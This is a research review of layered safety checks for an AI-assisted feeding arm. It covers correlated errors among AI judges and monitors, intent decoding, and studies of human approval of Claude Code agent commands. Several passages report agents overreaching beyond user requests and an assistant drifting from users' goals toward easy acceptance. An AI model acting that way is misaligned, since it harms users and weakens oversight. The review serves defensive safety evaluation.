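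Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests, a tenth of the actual number.

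About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder, though they also considered that testing might remove unique faults more easily than shared ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had used and corrected.

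Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one small program they studied, and most of their programmers had less than a year of professional experience. They published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* after supporters of multi-version programming strongly attacked the study. Later work with very different programmers has supported the main result.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against 115 predicted. Using different languages did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed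 at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Another shared fault arose because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Similarly, two teams building a feeding arm might both interpret "distance to the face" as distance to the nose.

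Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. However, much of the gain comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and trios 419 times. Voting protected well against one unusually bad program but very little against a mistake that most of the voters shared.

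In a larger study covering more kinds of task, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve language models. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%. This increase is a bad sign for safety layers, which matter most in unusual situations.

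Majority voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if their errors had been independent. When all five came from one model, the share fell to 24%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so a designer should not count one model's answers to two differently worded instructions as two independent checks.

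These experiments used majority votes, whereas any layer of the feeding arm can stop it. A veto catches more errors than a vote because only one layer has to detect the error, but a false alarm from any layer also stops the arm. Neither arrangement catches an error that every layer misses.

### Are the errors of AI models converging?

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some wrong answers would match by chance, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong options, but chance doesn't explain why the vote did worse than the best model.

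*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both erred, they agreed on the wrong answer more often if they were individually accurate, came from the same developer, or had the same base architecture. One weakness of this measure is that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and any competent model may tend to choose them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, and found that similarity also rose strongly with capability. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

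In code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, though several solutions from one strong model still failed together. The studies measure different things. Two programs by competent authors can fail on different tests, whereas two models that miss a multiple-choice question have only a few wrong answers to choose from. The evidence for convergence is therefore good for question answering and mixed for AI models in general. None of these studies tested models that check the actions of an assistive device.

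Even if errors do converge, better models can still make a device safer. Suppose two models improve from missing 10% of harmful actions each to missing 2%, while the chance that the second misses what the first has missed rises from 30% to 60%. The joint miss rate still falls, from 3% to 1.2%. But an assessor who assumed independence and multiplied the new miss rates would get 0.04%, which is too low by a factor of 30. Littlewood pointed out in 1996 that improving each component might leave the common faults behind and so raise the beta factor, though he found little hard evidence either way.

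### AI judges and fixed rules

The closest test of authorisation layers comes from software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gave 560 harmful actions to several AI judges and to a layer of fixed rules. Two judges from the same company each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2%. The fixed rules missed more than either judge, at 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. These figures count a referral to a human as a catch, which is only right if the human then stops the action.

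Choosing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. A layer's own miss rate also didn't predict how much it would add to the other layers. When Yang extended the rules, their miss rate fell by about a fifth, but the extra rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. The rules missed 52.9% of a separate set of cases they had not been written for, so a layer can be nearly independent and still not be much use.

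Yang could not determine why the judges failed together. Some actions may be hard for any judge, or the judges may share a flaw from their training. Estimates of the part due to difficulty ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and whether referrals counted as catches. The rest could be a shared flaw, or difficulty not captured by the measure. The distinction matters to designers because a judge with different training might remove a shared flaw, while a hard case calls for new information, such as another sensor.

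### Three measures of dependence

The **conditional miss rate** is the proportion of one layer's misses that the other layer also misses. Yang's two judges each missed 59 actions, and both missed 29 of them, so the conditional miss rate is 29/59, or 49%. If the judges' misses were independent, it would be 10.5%, the second judge's ordinary miss rate. This is the easiest measure to explain to a buyer. If the layers have different miss rates, it has two values, depending on which layer's misses are the denominator.

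The **phi correlation** compares the joint miss rate with the prediction from independence and puts the difference on a fixed scale:

$$\varphi = \frac{P_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the layers' miss rates, and *P*<sub>AB</sub> is their joint miss rate. A φ of 0 means no correlation, 1 means that the layers always miss the same actions, and a negative value means that their misses overlap less than chance would predict. But φ can reach 1 only if the miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 10% and the other 50%, φ can't exceed 0.33, so a value that looks modest may mean that the weaker layer catches nothing the stronger one misses.

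The **equivalent number of independent layers** is Yang's own measure. It answers the question of how many independent layers, all of the same average quality, would have produced the observed joint miss rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{AB}}{\ln \sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}$$

Two independent layers give an *n* of 2. If two layers have equal miss rates and always fail together, *n* is 1. When the miss rates differ, the minimum *n* is higher. In the example with miss rates of 10% and 50%, it is 1.54, even though the second layer catches nothing that the first misses. Yang therefore reports the minimum beside each result.

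The table applies the measures to the worked example and to Yang's results.

| Pair of layers | Joint miss rate | Conditional miss rate | φ | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each misses 10% | 1% | 10% | 0 | 2 |
| Worked example, two camera checks | 3.25% | 32.5% | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Worked example, camera and infrared | 0.75% | 7.5% | −0.03 | 2.12 |
| Yang, two AI judges | 5.2% | 49% | 0.43 | 1.32 |
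| Yang, fixed rules and one judge | 1.3% | 9% or 12% | −0.02 | 2.06 |

By this count, the second AI judge added about a third of an independent layer. The figure for the rules and the judge is less certain because it rests on only seven joint misses, and its 95% interval is 1.72 to 2.48. Yang tried to show formally that the rules and the judges were independent but could not. The data show no clear dependence but are too few to rule out a moderate amount.

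None of the three measures shows whether a pair is safe. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful actions score a perfect 2 but still let a quarter of those actions through. An assessor also needs the joint miss rate.

### When near-independence is plausible

Separate teams, companies and programming languages are weak evidence that layers are independent, and the use of different information is better evidence. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes "functional diversity", in which subsystems differ as much as possible in their principles, inputs and technology. For example, aircraft can carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles. On the feeding arm, a camera and a force sensor differ in this way, unlike two image models that share a camera.

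The layers should also use different methods of checking. Ghanem argues that fixed rules and mathematical proofs can restore independence from learned models, but only for the kinds of fault they cover, and Yang's results fit that view. For example, an allergy check that reads the barcode on a sauce bottle could be close to independent of one that recognises sauces by sight, but it would not work on a homemade sauce, which has no barcode.

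The lower layer must also set its limits without relying on the upper one. The arm's force limiter could use the joint angles to work out that the fork is near the headrest, then apply the 1-newton limit regardless of which phase the software above reports. The limiter would need its own power and timing, or a stop that works when either fails. Specifications need to be independent too. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which engineers wrote two independent specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the programs. This comparison can expose a wrong assumption unless both specifications contain it.

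Identical copies can sometimes help. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of software failures. Many of those failures depended on a momentary state that the second copy did not share. By the same logic, a second picture from a different angle might correct a face detection error caused by a reflection, but it would not help a model that cannot recognise peanut sauce.

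Finally, difficulty should vary little across the operating conditions, or the assessor should measure joint misses separately for easy and hard conditions. Two layers that look independent in a bright laboratory may not be at an evening meal. Until someone has tested both layers for common causes on the same harmful cases, the joint miss rate could be as high as the lower of the two individual rates. A cautious buyer whose layers miss 10% and 13% of harmful actions should therefore assume that 10% get past both.

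## How well can a device tell what its user wants?

No sensor measures directly what a person wants, so the intent layer has to work out which goal would explain the signals it receives. A common method is to give each possible goal a probability and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule when new input arrives:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{input}) = \frac{P(\text{input}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{input}\mid g)\,P(g)}$$

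Suppose the user of the composite feeding arm has chicken and potato on her plate. She has mostly chosen potato so far, so the software starts at 60% for potato and 40% for chicken. The eye tracker then registers a look at the chicken. In this invented example, it does so 80% of the time when she wants chicken and 30% of the time when she wants potato, because the two lie close together and people look around. The probability of chicken becomes

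$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.64$$

A second look at the chicken raises the probability that she wants chicken to 83%, and a third raises it to 93%. These figures assume that each reading is independent evidence. If the tracker's errors persist, because it has slipped to one side, for example, the second and third readings only repeat the first, and the probability should stay near 64%. The software's list of goals can also be incomplete. If she wants water but the list contains only chicken and potato, the software still divides 100% between those two.

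Real systems also face the problem of repeated evidence. In *User Evaluation of a Shared Robot Control System* (Dillen, Omidi and colleagues, 2024), participants chose a robot's action by imagining a movement while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The software selected an action after predicting the same movement five times. Each prediction used a two-second window of signal, but each window started only a quarter of a second after the previous one started, so neighbouring predictions shared seven-eighths of their data. Because of this overlap, the five predictions are much weaker evidence than five made from separate stretches of signal.

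A device can also use the path of the user's movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, compared a predictor that picks the nearest object with one that asks how large a detour the user would have made for each goal:

$$P(G\mid\text{path}) \propto P(G)\,e^{-(\text{cost so far}\,+\,\text{least cost from here to }G\,-\,\text{least cost from the start to }G)}$$

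Suppose the user has moved the fork 20 cm. The potato was 20 cm from the start and is now 12 cm away, so going to it would make the path 12 cm longer than the direct route. The chicken was 30 cm from the start and is now 14 cm away, a detour of 4 cm. The nearest-object rule picks the potato, while the detour rule favours the chicken. On recorded movements, the detour rule identified the right object for much more of the path. It worked less well when two objects lay in a line. It also relied on people taking short paths, but some users moved one joint at a time.

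### How much should the device help?

Once the device has predicted a goal, it can blend its own plan with the user's input, using the weight α described earlier. Dragan and Srinivasa called this policy blending and argued that α should depend on confidence in the prediction. They had eight students move their own arms to guide a robot's arm to grasp the farther of two objects. A "timid" mode never took over completely, while an "aggressive" mode took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. On hard tasks the aggressive mode was faster when the robot had the right goal, but the timid mode was faster whenever the robot had the wrong one. Aggressive help saved time overall only if the prediction was wrong in less than 16% of cases. That figure accounts only for time, so the acceptable error rate would be lower for a feeding arm, where a mistake could put an allergen in someone's mouth.

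Their confidence measure was max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the predicted object and *D* is a cut-off. With a cut-off of 40 cm, a hand passing 10 cm from the wrong object produces a confidence of 0.75. This number measures closeness, so it doesn't mean the prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

A later method, hindsight optimisation, avoids committing to one goal. For each possible next movement, it estimates the remaining effort to reach every goal, weights these estimates by the goals' probabilities, and picks the movement with the lowest total. With a 64% probability that the user wants chicken, the arm could move to a point above the plate that suits both items and commit later. The calculation assumes that the goal will become known after the next step, so the method never chooses an action just to learn the goal, such as pausing to ask.

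The user's reaction to the robot's movements gives more evidence of what they want. When the robot in the 2012 study headed for the wrong object, users quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control. But some users followed the robot's movements without realising that they were no longer in charge. Aggressive help also made users less precise, which made their goals harder to predict. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that users can't quickly tell that the robot has misread their goal until its path clearly departs from the one they want, and proposes movements that make the robot's goal obvious early. Making the goal obvious early is harder on a dinner plate, where the paths to chicken and potato may differ only in the last few centimetres.

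### Why a confident decoder can be wrong

A decoder is software that turns a signal into a predicted goal or command. It is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Researchers usually summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

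Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, studied confidence calibration for a device that aims to steady people with tremor or ataxia (poor coordination) while supporting their intended movements. If the device mistook a tremor for the start of a reach, its help could throw the user off balance. Their model predicted a person's next action, such as reaching or pouring, from kitchen recordings of 32 people. It chose the right one of 21 categories 40% of the time, but its confidence was far too high, with a calibration error of 0.40. Mapping each raw confidence score to the accuracy observed at that score in held-out data cut the error to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed, because the mapping adjusts only the confidence scores.

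The device would then act only if the corrected confidence reached a threshold τ. If confidence above τ is never off by more than ε, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{device acts}) \ge \tau - \varepsilon$$

With τ = 0.9 and ε = 0.04, at least 86% of the device's actions would be right. However, the 0.04 that Gaus and colleagues measured is an average over all confidence levels, while ε has to cover the worst level above the threshold. In their simulation, the device acted about a quarter of the time on a cautious setting and was right in roughly 80% of those cases. The simulation replayed smooth, healthy movements, so a correction learned from them may not hold for someone with a tremor.

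Recalibration also can't help much if the decoder is no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Kim and Parker Jones (2025) report such an EEG decoder in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*. As its average confidence rose from 35% to 94%, its accuracy stayed between 29% and 35%. Perfect recalibration would replace all those confidence scores with about 30%, and no threshold could then separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

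### GUARDIAN's safety rate

Kim and Parker Jones built GUARDIAN, a monitor that decides whether a decoded command should go ahead. They tested it on 5,184 recorded trials from nine healthy people, who imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. These movements stood for commands to grasp, release, move and rotate, but no participant controlled a robot.

GUARDIAN first checks the brain signal. It halts if the decoder's probabilities are spread too evenly over the four commands, if the recording contains too much muscle activity, or if the top choice keeps changing. It then checks whether the command makes sense for the robot, for example whether the target is within reach.

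The paper reports a "safety rate" of 94–97% with four decoders that were right 27–46% of the time, when chance would be 25%. The safety rate is the percentage of the monitor's decisions that were correct, meaning it halted when the decoder was wrong or let the command through when the decoder was right. A monitor that always halted would score 73% with the worst decoder, which was wrong 73% of the time, but the robot would do nothing.

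| Decoder | Decoder accuracy | Safety rate if always halting | GUARDIAN's safety rate | Trials halted | Wrong commands among those let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46% | 54% | 94.2% | 52.3% | 8% |
| Riemannian | 30% | 70% | 95.8% | 68.1% | 10% |
| Light CNN | 28% | 72% | 96.3% | 70.4% | 9% |
| RealIntent | 27% | 73% | 97.0% | 71.2% | 8% |

The last column is calculated from the others. EEGNet was wrong in 54% of trials, but GUARDIAN halted only 52.3%, so misses (wrong commands let through) must have exceeded false stops (correct commands halted) by 1.7 percentage points. Together they made up 5.8% of trials, so 3.75% were misses and 2.05% were false stops. GUARDIAN let 47.7% of commands through, and 3.75 out of 47.7 is about 8%. Roughly one in every ten to thirteen actions the robot carried out would therefore be unwanted.

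If correct, these results would still be a large improvement on the decoders alone. Kim and Parker Jones removed one part of the monitor at a time to show where the gain should come from. The safety rate fell by 7 to 12 percentage points without the check on evenly spread probabilities, and by 6 to 14 without the adjustment that tones down overconfident probabilities. It fell by 2 to 4 points without the muscle check, 1 to 2 without the check for changing choices, and 2 to 5 without the checks on the robot's plan.

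These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The most valuable check uses the decoder's own probabilities, yet none of the confidence thresholds tested scored better than halting every trial. The best score in that test was 70.3%, while a monitor using only confidence scored 71–78% in the ablation. Someone needs to reproduce the 94–97% result before a designer relies on it.

For the noise test, Kim and Parker Jones report a safety rate of 36.5% in the clean condition and 98.1% "correct interventions" with added noise. They don't explain why clean signals scored so far below the 94–97% in the main test. Perhaps the monitor rarely halted in the clean condition, since a monitor that never halts would score the same as the decoder's accuracy, which averaged 33%. The 98.1% is also puzzling. If noise reduced a decoder to guessing, it would be right a quarter of the time. No monitor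 could recognise those lucky guesses, and always halting would score 75%. The two percentages may measure different things. The significance test doesn't resolve this, because the numbers in its formula give a *t* value of 9.9, not the 3.283 printed in the paper.

### Different days, tired users and better signals

The same four decoders had reached 51–59% accuracy on validation data but only 27–46% on the final test. Brain signals, electrode positions and the user's state all change between sessions. EEGNet's accuracy also fell within a session, from 48.2% to 42.9% over 50 minutes, while its average confidence fell only from 61% to 59%. GUARDIAN halted more often, and its safety rate rose from 93.8% to 95.2% even though the device became less useful.

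Accuracy also varies between people, ranging with EEGNet from 41% to 51% across nine healthy adults aged 24 to 35. Farhadi and colleagues recommend combining several signals and adapting the software to each user. Dillen and colleagues trained a new decoder in every session, using only that day's data. In their final phase, twelve able-bodied participants completed 83% of runs using brain signals and gaze, and 100% using gaze alone. They also felt more tired with the brain interface, so someone who can control their gaze may be better off without it.

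Implants have produced much better results. According to Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026), the man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who used a speech implant at home achieved 99% accuracy over two years of independent daily use. NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) describes an implant that lets people with paralysis speak and gesture together through an avatar. Low accuracy is therefore a limit of particular signals and decoders rather than of all brain interfaces. Still, one person's success with speech doesn't show how accurately the same implant would control a feeding arm, or how well it would work for someone else.

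Help from AI can compensate for a weak signal. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, UCLA Samueli's AI copilot improved the performance of a participant with paralysis almost fourfold, and the participant could not do the block-moving task without it. But the success rate alone doesn't show how much of the choice of target came from the participant.

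### Fluent output that misses the meaning

Suppose a user tries to say "I do not want the peanut sauce" through a speech interface, and the decoder drops the word "not". The remaining sentence is normal English, so a language model would not detect the error. The usual measure is the share of words that are wrong, which here is one in seven, or 14%. The error rate would be the same if the decoder had replaced "the" with "a", which would do no harm.

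Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, uses "intent fidelity" for how well the final output matches what the user meant. The paper warns that an adaptive assistant may improve on short-term signs of success, such as fluency or quick acceptance, while moving away from the user's goals. For example, a tired user may accept a sentence that is only roughly right because correcting it would take a minute. An assistant that learns from her acceptance will then offer more sentences like it. Nagarajan argues that this could happen but gives no data on how often it does. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, argues more broadly that a decoder can meet its training objective and still fail its user.

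Intent fidelity is easiest to measure when researchers set the goal, as in copying a sentence or moving a block to a marked place. Measuring it becomes harder as the technology improves and users can choose their own goals. Paradromics (2026) announced that the first user of its implant had progressed from copying sentences to choosing her own words, answering open questions and talking to her grandchildren by phone. In free conversation, only she could judge whether the words were what she meant.

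Users can first record their choice through a more reliable channel, such as an eye tracker that the assistant can't access, and researchers can then compare that record with the final output. Nagarajan suggests feeding identical brain signals to a decoder alone, a decoder with AI completion, and a version whose completions account for uncertainty. Any difference in fidelity must then come from the assistance. Researchers could also feed the assistant signals from a trial in which the user wanted something else. If the arm still delivers the block to the original target, the AI is supplying the goal.

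Nagarajan also proposes asking users whether the output feels like their own, timing their corrections and counting how often they override the system. These measures are practical for home use, but few overrides may mean either that the assistant is accurate or that the user has given up correcting it.

### Errors that look like valid requests

Later layers can detect an intent error if it leaves a trace in the signal or conflicts with information they have. For example, they can reject a command when the decoder's choice keeps changing, the object is out of reach, or the food is on the user's allergy list. If a command passes such checks, they can't detect that the user wanted something else.

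GUARDIAN's rules for the robot block invalid commands, but not valid commands that the user didn't intend. The robot may grasp only if its hand is empty, and may release only if it is holding something. Suppose the robot is holding a cup of tea and the user wants to rotate it. If the decoder outputs "grasp", the rules block the command because the hand is already full. If it outputs "release", the command is valid and the robot drops the cup. If it outputs "move", the command is valid as long as the destination is reachable and the arm is in a safe position. If those conditions are met and the three errors are equally likely, the rules catch one error in three.

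The same applies when the feeding arm brings the wrong food, delivers a bite too late or offers one after mistaking a yawn for a request, because each action would be acceptable if she had asked for it. Catching these errors requires separate evidence of what she wants now, either from a second signal that doesn't share the first one's errors or from her response when the device asks her to confirm.

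## Does asking a person to approve actions prevent harm?

A confirmation step prevents harm only if the person notices that an action is wrong and refuses it. Anthropic ran one large test of how often people do so in Claude Code, its AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask permission first by default, but in August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these prompts with "auto mode", in which an automatic check blocks commands that look risky. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the test, which the company ran before the change.

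Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of a routine one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

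The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person who can veto whatever the automatic check lets through reduces misses only slightly, from 116 commands (11.0%) to 110 (10.4%). The person catches just 5.2% of the check's misses. If the two missed independently, the person would catch about 16 of the 116, and a shortfall this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder than average for people too. Adding the check to a person working alone, by contrast, cuts misses from 910 to 110.

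Yang's tests of AI judges counted every referral to a human as a catch. If the human behaved like these testers, about six out of seven referred actions would still go ahead.

Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers weren't risking their own code, so developers at work may be more careful. The company also doesn't report how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands in the experiment, so some of the check's advantage could come from blocking more commands overall, whether safe or harmful.

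Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

### Approving steps and approving plans

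Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show inattention, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% is better evidence, though those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways.

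Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. They clearly engage more with plans. But users can reject a plan because they want a different approach, so 39% isn't the rate at which they catch dangerous plans.

The user of the feeding arm could approve a plan for the whole meal, such as chicken first, then potato, no sauce, and a pause after each bite. She would then make one decision instead of perhaps forty. But she might cough or change her mind during the meal, so she would still need a way to delay or stop each bite.

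Decisions made in advance can also be worse than those made on the spot. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote permission rules before an AI agent started work, and others answered prompts while it worked. In the initial randomised sample, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the user had asked for) than the prompts did. The 95% interval was 10 to 40 points, and only 16 people in this comparison had written rules.

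People who tire of prompts often switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either bypassed Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The Washington arm's auto-continue setting also lets users skip repeated approvals.

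A device could also stop prompting automatically once the user has said yes often enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a feeding arm stopped asking after twenty approvals in a row, the user might have given those approvals because she was tired.

### What the person sees

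Other experiments found much higher refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who answered prompts throughout refused about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Many of the unsafe requests were harmful only because of an earlier step. For example, the agent might ask to send a report to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had told it not to share. Each of four groups of 20 saw a different kind of prompt.

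| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

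The most informative prompt reduced misses by more than half, but it also increased false stops and doubled the time per decision. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, which only reorganised those facts, may have made no difference, because the adjusted estimate ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

On the feeding arm, a message organised this way might read "This piece has sauce from the satay dish. You asked for no peanuts." If each message took an extra 17 seconds to read, as in the study, showing one for each of forty bites would add 11 minutes to the meal. The arm could show a message only when something was unusual, but one based on a misidentified sauce would falsely reassure her. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and call for a study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong.

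Half of the requests in their study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. That may help explain why they refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest prompt, while Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, refused 13.6%. A feeding arm in daily use is closer to the testers' situation, since most bites are safe.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who supervised or reviewed an agent that looked up information on the web.

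In the first study, the agent listed its steps as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent had usually failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough.

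The third study tested an improved checklist against the original display. Participants who spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the checklist, compared with 271 with the original. But accuracy barely changed, rising from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the checklist and 3.6 with the original. For the feeding arm, a row of green ticks beside "face found", "path clear" and "food matches request" might likewise make users more confident when they approve a wrong action.

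Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A user might fail to stop the arm because no warning has appeared, or approve a bite because the screen has labelled it safe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

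Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They changed them more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5%) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while this difference hardly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may help. But the cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, against 52% for the public, so they had better reason to trust their own judgement.

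Participants in that experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The feeding arm's user similarly chooses chicken before the arm moves, but when she presses the switch, she is judging the arm's proposal. She may also check its proposals less carefully as the arm improves. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

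### When to ask

If users' attention is limited, a designer has to choose which steps the agent should check with them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a problem of saving time. An early mistake can spoil all the later steps if the agent checks only at the end, but checking after every step may save the user little time over doing the task herself.

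Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is correct, and the agent will next ask after step *j*. The expected time to finish is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P(\text{no error})\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P(\text{first error at } m)\,\big(t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\big)$$

where *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed step *k*. Asking always costs the confirmation time. If there has been no error, the agent carries on from step *j*. If the first error was at step *m*, the user has to find it and explain the correction, and the agent has to redo its work from there. A program starts at the last step, where no time remains, and works backwards to find the best place for each question.

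Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting schedules with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. In the shopping task, the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right, so it had a 34% chance of finishing without an error. Asking participants at the scheduled points reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with asking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Nearly all the savings came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% more.

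The model counts only time and assumes that the user can recognise an error and the agent can redo the work. But the agent cannot undo a bite of peanut sauce after the user has swallowed it. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone.

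A simple rule that includes harm is to ask when

$$p \times d \times H > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful or unwanted, *d* is the share of such actions that the person would stop if asked, *H* is the harm such an action would cause, and *c* is the burden of asking, including effort and wrongly stopped actions. Designers often treat *d* as 1. If frequent questions lowered *d* from 17% to 5%, as they may have done for Anthropic's testers, each question would prevent less than a third as much harm.

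For the feeding arm, this favours asking for approval once, just before the fork moves towards the user's face. Asking before skewering as well would prevent little harm, because the arm can still put back the wrong item. An extra question would make more sense when something has changed, such as a new dish on the table.

### A second person

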